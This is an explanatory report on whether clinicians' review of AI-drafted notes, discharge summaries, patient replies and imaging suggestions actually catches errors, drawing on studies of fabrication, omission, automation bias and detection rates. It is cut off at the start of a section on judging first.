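# Meaningful human review of AI outputs in clinical care

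## What happens between an AI output and a patient's care?

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to turn recorded consultations into visit notes, condense hospital stays into discharge summaries, draft replies to patients' messages, mark suspicious areas on scans and propose prescriptions. In most of these uses, a clinician is supposed to check the output before it affects the patient, an arrangement commonly called "human in the loop". The output remains a draft until the approval decision, when the clinician signs, sends, accepts or rejects it.

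The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians shifting from decision-makers to reviewers of AI, acting as the "final filter" for whatever the system produces. This filter protects patients only if the clinician can find an error, has the time and authority to act on it, and can stop or correct the output before it affects care. Review that meets these conditions is meaningful. An approval step doesn't guarantee meaningful review, because a doctor can sign a whole clinic's notes without reading them.

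### From data to draft to care

Ambient scribes are tools that listen to a consultation and write the visit note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the steps. A phone, tablet or laptop picks up the sound through its microphone and converts it into numbers, from which speech-recognition software computes a probable sequence of words. Other software groups the speech by speaker and assigns each speaker a role, such as clinician or patient. A language model, a program that builds text by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation, then generates the note from the transcript and a set of formatting instructions. Each stage works only from the previous stage's output, so if the microphone misses a word, later stages have no recording of it to go back to. A finding that the doctor saw but did not say aloud may never enter the system.

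The draft then goes to the clinician. At the University of California, Irvine, the tool drafts up to four parts of the note (history, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan), and clinicians choose which parts to insert, edit them and sign the note. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 of these clinicians about what they change and why. Much of the editing concerned accuracy, but the clinicians also rewrote notes to satisfy billing rules and to protect themselves legally.

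Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that staff use the signed note for referrals, scheduling, letters to the patient and handover. Most of these staff were not at the consultation, so if the draft recorded something the doctor only considered as a decision, they have little means of telling. The signing clinician was there, but often checks the draft after the visit, from memory, with several similar consultations in between.

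A discharge summary draws on far more material, much of it about events the reviewer did not witness. The summary covers the diagnoses, the course of the hospital stay, medicines, allergies, test results and the follow-up plan. This information comes from admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and laboratory and imaging results, and roughly 80% of it is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (2026). One clinician often has to compile it all for a patient treated by a whole team. Once signed, the summary goes to whoever looks after the patient next. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* (2026) calls the discharge report the main means of communication between hospital and outpatient care and links its quality to medication safety, follow-up and readmission within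 30 days. A general practitioner who renews a prescription from the summary may never open the hospital record.

Chart summaries use similar material for a different reader, a doctor who is about to see a patient and needs to know what has happened so far. A summary affects care by shaping what the doctor believes, and it may do so without anyone signing it.

For patient messages, the system takes the patient's question, sometimes with parts of the record, and drafts an answer. The clinician can edit the draft or start from a blank reply, and approves the message by clicking send. The patient may then act on the advice with no other professional involved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found 35 studies of such drafts. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use, and the time saved was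 uncertain. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), clinicians who kept at least a tenth of the draft spent a median of 53 seconds reading before they acted, against 34 seconds for those who began with a blank reply. They then spent 74 seconds writing, against 88. The extra reading offset the time saved in writing, so the total was about two and a half minutes either way.

Image tools analyse X-rays, CT, MRI and other scans. *Clinical AI in Radiology* (Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that outlines an organ or tumour, draws a box around a possible abnormality, or assigns a label such as benign or malignant. Newer models also write a draft report directly from the image. The radiologist compares the output with the scan and issues the final report, which the referring doctor uses to decide on treatment. Risk scores use data in the patient's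 record to estimate the chance of a future or hidden problem. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) notes that hospitals are building systems to catch sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and to suggest which patients need more help to stay out of hospital. A score has no text to correct, but the clinician can act on it or disregard it. Some alerts and flags influence care before anyone has approved them.

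The path to the patient is shortest for a proposed order, which is an instruction to give a drug, run a test or make a referral. Once a clinician signs the order, a pharmacist or nurse can carry it out within minutes. Orders are also a second record of what the clinician decided, and they can conflict with the narrative note. Preston and colleagues warn that a scribe may record a tentative discussion as a definite action, so that the note doesn't match the actual orders.

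### How drafts go wrong

Fabrication, which many authors call hallucination, is content that the sources do not support. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), an AI summary of a simulated primary care record stated that the doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because of "worsening control". The record gave another reason: the patient had tolerated the starting dose of metformin, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show how well the diabetes was under control. Because the dose had in fact been raised, a reader who checked only the dose change would have missed the invented explanation.

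An omission is clinically relevant information that the sources contain and the output lacks. Clinicians at Irvine told Guo and colleagues that they often had to put back "pertinent negatives", such as symptoms the patient had denied, which help a later reader see why the doctor ruled out a diagnosis. Omissions appear to be more common than fabrications. Kuhn cites a simulated test of five scribe products in which omissions made up about three-quarters of all errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on chart summaries and reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucination. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026) found that 6.8% of discharge summaries at a Dutch hospital scored low for completeness, and attributed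 those scores to omissions rather than fabrications. Omissions matter for review because a careful reader can question an invented sentence on the page but may have nothing to prompt a question about missing information.

Wrong attribution assigns true information to the wrong person. One draft at Irvine attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Kuhn explains that this can happen when the software transcribes the words correctly but links them to the wrong speaker, so a doctor's question is recorded as the patient's complaint, or family history as the patient's own. The resulting sentence is usually fluent and medically plausible.

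AI summaries can present information that was once correct as if it were still current. In *Information Extraction and Summarization for Neurovascular Consultations with GPT-4o*, an OpenAI model summarised patients' reports and in two cases listed a drug as current although a report had marked it "to be stopped". *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (2026) describes related errors, in which the model presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and attributed earlier test results to the current visit. Giving the model worked examples substantially reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

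Published error rates are hard to compare, partly because researchers define errors differently. *Beyond human ears* (2025) reports hallucination rates of around 1–3% in some studies of AI scribes, but notes that some researchers count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions and clinical inconsistencies. Kuhn cites one study in which 70% of draft notes contained at least one error of any kind. These figures can both be right because they measure different things. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (2026), a study in a Japanese hospital, counts outdated values as a type of hallucination, and they accounted for 12 of the 19 errors it found. Only six were fabrications in the narrower sense, such as comorbidities the patient did not have, but evaluators rated about 83% of those as major, compared with 42% of the outdated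 or otherwise misplaced items. With so few cases the percentages are rough, but they suggest that the number of errors is a poor guide to the harm they could do.

In a two-month pilot, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 clinic notes. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), they assessed 356 of the notes and scored each error from 0 to 5 according to the harm it might cause if nobody corrected it. Some errors are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a cardiology clinic where the stomach drug pantoprazole appeared as the Dutch word for plant care. The clinic also caught an error that reads like ordinary medical prose. After a patient had talked about past cancer treatment, a cardiology draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy".

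### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and give too little weight to evidence against it. AHRQ notes that it is strongest when people are short of time or have a heavy workload. Since hospitals often buy AI tools to relieve those pressures, the clinicians who most want the help may be least able to check the tools' output. In the metformin example, a reviewer with automation bias might open the record, see no new blood test, and still let "worsening control" stand because the summary was worded confidently.

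Human-factors researchers distinguish this from automation complacency, a failure to monitor a system closely, especially one that is usually right. A complacent reviewer would not open the record at all. The two can occur together, and visit notes encourage both. Most of a typical draft is accurate, so a clinician who has read fifty good ones has reason to expect the next to be good, and Preston and colleagues expect review to become more cursory as drafts come to seem "good enough". Kuhn observes that a note that reads as though a colleague wrote it may also discourage scrutiny. AHRQ warns that a doctor who did not write the note may remember less of the consultation, and so have less to check the draft against, because people retain information better when they have produced it themselves.

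The people Guo and colleagues interviewed found and fixed many errors, but they could only report errors that somebody had noticed. How often reviewers find and fix errors has to be measured.

### What "human in the loop" promises

Taken literally, the phrase means that a person must act on an AI output, usually by approving it, before it takes effect. It doesn't cover how well that person can check the output.

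The loop in "human in the loop" was originally a control loop, in which a machine measures how far something is from where it should be and corrects the difference. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the phrase to military engineering. It was probably in spoken use in the 1940s, and the first clear published example the paper found is in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory. Engineers trying to make missile fire-control systems more precise treated the human operator as a component, which was awkward because people adapt and are hard to describe mathematically. An influential 1954 paper recommended that the operator's task be no more complex than that of a simple amplifier. Having a person watch over the machine for safety was a separate and secondary idea.

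The spaceflight literature was using the phrase "man in the loop" by the 1960s, when it appeared as the title of a volume in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a series for NASA. In that series, Smith (1967) wrote that a pilot in command needs adequate information to exercise judgement and adequate means to interrupt or alter any automatic function. The pilot must also already be actively following the system, because a person who takes over control may need 15 to 30 seconds to adjust. A clinician reviewing an AI draft needs much the same things, though the pace is slower.

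Later definitions mostly specify the person's position in the decision process. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into three categories by how much humans are involved. A weapon with a human in the loop uses force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop can act by itself, but an operator can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop needs no human input. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI defined human in the loop as the capability for a person to intervene in every decision cycle of a system. Crootof and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a person involved in one particular algorithmic decision. They consider this definition misleading but use it because most regulators think of the term that way.

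DiNapoli (2026), writing about military AI in *The End of the Loop*, objects that the phrase "in the loop" sets no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement. He also shows that whether someone is in the loop depends on which process is meant. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if it is keeping a safe distance. Medicine has the same ambiguity. A doctor who orders antibiotics after a sepsis alert is in the loop of treatment, but had no part in determining that this patient would trigger an alert and the patient in the next bed would not.

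The reviewer's role is also unclear. Crootof and colleagues list several possible roles, including correcting errors, bearing accountability, slowing a process down and simply being a "warm body". A hospital that cites clinician review as a safeguard is relying on the clinician to correct errors, but a signature alone is enough to establish who is accountable. Preston and colleagues argue that, for AI scribes, asserting that a human is in the loop does not by itself establish that anyone has controlled the risk.

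### A fictional case

The following case is fictional and is not clinical advice. A 74-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause clots and strokes. She takes apixaban, a blood thinner that lowers this risk but makes bleeding more likely. Hospital staff record apixaban on her admission medication list. On day 3 she has a bleed, and the ward team stops the drug. On day 5 a cardiologist writes in the record that she should restart apixaban at discharge. The same day, a gastroenterologist writes that she should wait until day 12.

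On day 6 an AI system drafts her discharge summary. The draft does not mention the bleed. It contains the line "continue apixaban" and cites the admission medication list as the source.

The draft includes the instruction "continue apixaban", but the patient is not currently taking it, and the reviewing doctor would have to notice this. The cited list is genuine and includes the drug, but it dates from before the bleed. The summary omits the bleed, so the doctor would have to remember it or find it elsewhere in the record. Two specialists also still disagree about when to restart apixaban, and the instruction gives the doctor no reason to suspect this.

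## How often do clinicians catch AI errors?

A clinician's detection rate is the share of errors in AI outputs that the clinician finds. Researchers need the total number of errors to calculate it, and hospitals usually don't know that number for their signed notes. Many studies therefore use simulations in which doctors review outputs whose errors the researchers have already identified. The number of errors that get past review also depends on how many the drafts contained.

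### Errors in the drafts

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) checked consultation notes written by GPT-4, an OpenAI large language model (LLM) that newer models have since overtaken. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly mock primary care appointments, and varied the instructions and processing steps. Two doctors checked each note sentence by sentence against the transcript for fabrications, and the transcript against the note for omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

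Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained fabrications, and 84 of these (44%) were major. Some were pure invention, but 56 of the 191 contradicted the consultation by negating a clinically relevant fact. Major fabrications were most common in the plan, which sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients.

The doctors also found 1,712 omissions among the 49,590 sentences of the transcripts, a rate of 3.45%. About 17% of the omissions were major, so an omission was less likely to be major than a fabrication was. But there were so many omissions that the major ones outnumbered the major fabrications 286 to 84.

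A rate per sentence can make errors sound rarer than they are for someone signing whole notes. The 84 major fabrications amount to 0.65% of sentences, or about one in 155. If every sentence carries that risk independently of the others, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one major fabrication is:

1 − (1 − 0.0065)^30 ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, because one misunderstanding can produce several wrong sentences in the same note. The errors would then be concentrated in fewer notes. The 84 major fabrications affected at most 84 of the 450 notes (19%), so the 18% estimate is close to the highest possible with these data.

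The result also depends heavily on how the developers set up the model. In one experiment, the software broke the transcript into a list of facts before writing the note, and this set-up alone produced 25 of the 84 major fabrications. Excluding that experiment, the same calculation gives roughly 13%, assuming its notes were of average length. The two best set-ups produced one and two major fabrications in 25 notes. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting instructions, so they had an interest in showing that adjustments could reduce the errors.

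*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a two-month scribe pilot in which physicians assessed 356 drafts from real appointments. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts and fabrications in 11.5%. In another 9.3%, the software misrecorded something said during the visit or attributed it to the wrong person. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician judged that an error posed a serious or imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

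The pilot's figures probably undercount the errors. The physicians assessed their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, and no one independently checked their assessments against the recordings, so any errors they missed went uncounted. At the per-sentence rate that Asgari and colleagues found, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one fabrication, major or minor, which is three times the share that the pilot physicians reported. Differences in software and definitions could explain the gap, but errors that the physicians missed could also contribute.

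Clinicians' own notes also contain errors. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript, the clinicians fabricated slightly more than the model and omitted less. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of AI documentation, reports the opposite, that AI omits less and fabricates more. Neither finding settles whether AI drafts are worse than clinicians' notes. A draft can be as accurate as a clinician's own note and still need checking, because the clinician did not choose its contents and may not know where it is weak.

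### Detection in simulated reviews

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested what doctors do with faulty draft replies to patients. According to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians edited the replies as they saw fit and "sent" them.

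Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

On average, the 20 physicians caught about one-third of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error. Only five noticed the problem in the reply about the child, and only one corrected all four drafts.

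Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the reply but left the error in. A hospital that counted edited drafts as properly reviewed would have included these replies. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, physicians could catch a smaller share of errors in practice, where serious errors may be rarer. In the simulation, 22% of the drafts were faulty, whereas physicians in the scribe pilot found a serious error in about 5%. The simulation was small, and its four errors are too few to show which kinds of error physicians usually catch.

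A study of junior clinicians, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, reportedly found an even lower rate. Ashoo (2026), a physician, writes in the newsletter article *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the clinicians detected 15.8% of the fabrications in medical information from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. About 13% of them found none in the scenarios they assessed. They were also no better at finding fabrications when the clinical stakes were higher. If that result holds more widely, a health service cannot assume that its reviewers will catch dangerous errors more often than trivial ones.

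Ashoo's account doesn't give the number of clinicians or fabrications, so readers can't judge how precise the 15.8% is. He notes that the encounters were simulated and that the result may not apply to experienced doctors. The task also differed from the one Biro and colleagues used. Checking medical information requires knowledge of medicine, while checking a reply to a patient also requires noticing which details of the message matter. The difference between 16% and one-third therefore doesn't show that senior doctors are twice as good at finding errors.

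Bad AI suggestions can mislead doctors despite their experience and training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which flawed ChatGPT suggestions misled even physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

### When the wrong answer seems well supported

A low detection rate could mean that doctors lack the knowledge to see that an output is wrong, or that they had the right answer and abandoned it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by recording what each doctor thought before seeing the AI's answer.

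Forty-six physicians who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions, for a total of 736 decisions. After giving their own answer, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and links to the passages it used. The researchers told the physicians to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer, separately from whether they thought the answer was right. The physicians could then keep or change their own answer. The invitation did not tell them that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

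The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. As a group, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

When CORA was wrong, however, the physicians were less accurate after seeing its answer. The published counts imply that there were 92 such decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of them before seeing CORA's answer and in only 31 afterwards. They gave up 17 correct answers, and they never found the right answer in the 44 cases where their first answer was also wrong. Their final answer was therefore right in about a third of the 92 cases. That is similar to the detection rate in Biro and colleagues' study, although choosing the right option in a quiz is a different task from finding an error in a draft.

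Whether the physicians kept a correct answer depended largely on how they judged CORA's citations. In 48 decisions, the physician was right and CORA was wrong. In 25 of these, the physician judged that none of the cited passages supported CORA's answer, and kept the correct answer 23 times. In the other 23 decisions, the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer, and abandoned the correct answer 15 times.

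Chanda and colleagues suggest that passages on the right topic made wrong answers look better supported than they were. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug but lack the evidence needed to settle the question. Trusting apparent support was reasonable for most questions, although it could lead physicians to accept wrong answers that looked supported. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support for CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not.

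The admission medication list in the fictional discharge case could mislead a doctor in the same way, because it includes apixaban and the doctor may take that as confirmation.

The finding about citations rests on just 23 decisions. Physicians kept their correct answer in 35% of them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations to answers, so the questions where a wrong answer seemed well supported may have been harder. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the overall improvement may have come from having a second look. The physicians were also told not to consult textbooks or colleagues, which they could do in a clinic.

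### Evidence from clinical practice

The strongest evidence here that review removes errors from real notes predates AI scribes. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that doctors at two US health organisations dictated in 2016. Speech-recognition software converted each dictation to text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

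At first, 63.6% of the notes contained at least one clinically significant error (one that could plausibly affect the patient's care or cause problems with billing or litigation). Transcriptionists brought this down to 14.7%, and it fell to 7.8% after the doctors reviewed and signed the notes. O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference, but they do not mention the transcriptionists' part in it.

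| Stage | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition text | 468 | 138 of 217 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 32 of 217 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor signed | 21 | 17 of 217 (7.8%) |

Clinically significant errors fell by 447 between the first version and the last, and 427 of that reduction came at the transcriptionists' stage. The doctors then cut the remaining errors by about half. This is better than the detection rates in the simulations, and it deserves some weight because these were real patients' notes.

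The doctors had an easier task, however, because they were checking notes they had dictated themselves and knew what the text was supposed to say. Many speech-recognition errors also look odd on the page, as when the software turned "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated". Others read smoothly, such as one that replaced a transplant drug with a heart drug, and these are closer to the errors in a language model's draft.

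Some doctors appear to have signed notes without reading them closely. When transcriptionists cannot make out a word, they leave question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Trained annotators also missed errors, even though finding them was their only task. In a sample of 33 notes, each of the two annotators missed about 22% of the errors the other marked, although most of the errors that only one of them noticed were minor.

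In the live pilots in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians edited nearly every draft they used, which also gives a different impression from Biro and colleagues' simulation. Clinicians may be less willing to send a draft untouched when a real patient will read it. The pilots don't show how many errors clinicians catch, because a clinician can shorten a reply or make it friendlier without noticing that its advice is wrong.

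Editing figures from the scribe pilot also cannot provide a detection rate, because the pilot assessed drafts but did not check the signed notes for remaining errors. Physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) exactly as the AI had drafted them, and in the median note they changed 9% of the words. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Heavy editing may reflect a physician's taste in wording, and an unedited note may have needed no changes, since physicians reported no problems in about two-thirds of the drafts they assessed.

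Simulations may underestimate how often clinicians catch AI errors, because doctors in a simulation have never met the patient, face no consequences if they miss something, and may have less information than they would at work. A doctor who spent twenty minutes with a patient that morning is more likely to notice a symptom the AI invented. Simulations may also overestimate detection, because participants know that researchers are studying them, nobody interrupts them with an urgent call, and the researchers usually plant more errors than a clinician would meet in the same number of real drafts.

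Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task. A doctor checking a note of their own consultation has first-hand knowledge of the patient that participants in a simulation lack. A doctor signing a discharge summary for a patient treated by a whole team has much less of that knowledge, and may be in nearly the same position as those participants. O'Kane and colleagues have low confidence in the evidence on accuracy and clinical risk because most of it comes from simulations and single-site evaluations. Hospitals can therefore use the available detection rates to work out what might happen under different assumptions, but should not treat any of them as their own rate.

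### How many errors pass review

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 drafts, and 50 of them each contain one consequential error, meaning one that could change the patient's care if nobody corrects it. This is close to the 5.3% of drafts in which the pilot physicians found a serious error. Suppose also that reviewers correct every error they find and introduce no new ones. The number of errors that pass is then the number in the drafts multiplied by the share that reviewers miss:

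errors that pass = errors in the drafts × (1 − detection rate)

| Detection rate | Errors found | Errors that pass | Approved drafts that still contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 8 | 42 | about 1 in 24 |
| 30% | 15 | 35 | about 1 in 29 |
| 60% | 30 | 20 | 1 in 50 |

The lowest rate is roughly what Ashoo reports for junior clinicians, and 30% is slightly below the average in Biro and colleagues' simulation. The highest rate is somewhat better than the doctors achieved with dictated notes in 2016, but two in every five consequential errors would still reach the record or the patient.

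At this error rate, a clinician who signs 20 drafts a day would encounter about one consequential error a day. If the clinician caught 30% of these, they would approve about seven errors every ten working days. Not all of them would cause harm, because a pharmacist might query a dose, or a patient might know that a doctor had stopped one of their medicines. But these later checks also miss some errors, and the people who make them often have less information about the decision than the clinician who signed.

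Adding a second reviewer can help a great deal if that person has the time and the original source. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 4.5% of the clinically significant errors remained after both a transcriptionist and the doctor had reviewed the text. At that rate, about two of the 50 errors in this example would remain. This estimate is optimistic because the transcriptionists were professionals whose whole job was to correct the text, and speech-recognition errors are often easier to spot than a plausible fabrication or a missing fact.

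Improving the AI's drafts can reduce missed errors as much as improving the review. If a better system halved the number of consequential errors to 25 and reviewers still caught 30%, they would miss about 18. If the hospital instead kept the original system and doubled its reviewers' detection rate to 60%, they would miss 20.

Biro and colleagues' explanation implies that better drafts might make reviewers less careful. If the number of errors halved from 50 to 25 and detection fell from 30% to 16%, 21 errors would pass. This is more than the 18 that would pass if detection stayed at 30%, but well below the original 35. Even if reviewers caught no errors, only 25 would pass, so patients would be safer overall, although the clinician's approval would no longer be protecting them.

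## Do training, explanations or judging first help?

Hospitals can try to catch more AI errors by making reviewers more careful. They might give the job to experienced doctors, train staff to expect errors, buy software that explains its answers, or have doctors reach their own judgement before seeing the AI's.

General suspicion of AI is not enough, because a doctor who rejected every suggestion would avoid the bad ones but lose the good ones too. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on "algorithm aversion" found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Researchers testing a remedy therefore need to measure how doctors respond to correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

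### Experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. They saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

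| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of these images wrong. The very experienced group had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

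The size of the advantage is uncertain because that group had only five people. The table also compares images with correct suggestions to images with wrong ones, and gives no score for the same images without AI, so some of the gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions.

Another experiment suggests how a wrong AI suggestion can make radiologists' expertise less useful. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cases less, and even an experienced radiologist has to look at a subtle tumour properly to recognise it.

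Some evidence does suggest that experience helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, in which a higher level of training appeared to protect strongly against automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The trainees worked from written descriptions instead of images, and the researchers want larger studies to confirm the result.

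Experience probably helps most when an error conflicts with medical knowledge. In the fictional discharge case, "continue apixaban" is ordinary advice for a patient with atrial fibrillation. A senior doctor who doesn't know about the bleed has hardly any more reason to question it than a junior doctor.

### Training

Training could teach doctors that AI makes plausible errors and how to check for them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed the 20-hour course mentioned earlier. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate outputs critically.

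Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) along with the usual references. Half the physicians received sound recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. The trial protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify.

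Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The score included their list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next tests they proposed. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

The 76.1% covers all six cases, although only three contained errors. If these physicians did as well as the comparison group on the three cases without errors, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. The effect may have been even larger among physicians who read a flawed recommendation, because NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

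Both groups had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse. But the result means a hospital shouldn't treat a course of this length as sufficient protection.

A course can teach doctors that some recommendations will be wrong, but not which ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. Those who saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. This suggests that trained doctors can still benefit from help deciding which recommendations to check.

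### Explanations

An explanation can help a doctor find a flaw in the AI's reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), cited in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), clinicians assessing written cases became less accurate when they received systematically biased AI recommendations, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

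Visual explanations typically highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, but the doctor still has to judge whether those parts support the diagnosis. The system in the mammography experiment could display a heat map, according to RSNA, and the radiologists still followed many of its wrong suggestions.

Highlighting the areas of an image that influenced an AI's prediction may add little, even when the prediction itself is useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a map of the influential areas. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

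Written explanations have produced better results, though the reason is unclear. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists were asked to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis on its own, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

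Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI. The other two formats did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors.

Their data on wrong diagnoses only weakly support this conclusion. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. With the ranked list, they adopted the wrong top diagnosis in 80.0% of such cases. A list may suggest that the AI has already considered and rejected the alternatives.

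GPT-4 also diagnosed more cases correctly when it reasoned step by step (80%) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%) or a list (65% for the top item), so the radiologists may have done better partly because they received better answers. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect in an analysis limited to cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. But that analysis excluded cases in which AI support could have made the most difference, and radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning in a separate statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct.

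A fluent explanation can persuade doctors to agree with an AI even when it gives them no good reason to. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with AI diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. In the discharge case, the AI could truthfully explain why patients with atrial fibrillation take apixaban, which would make the wrong instruction look better supported. A source link at least gives the doctor something to check outside the AI's own account.

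### Judging first

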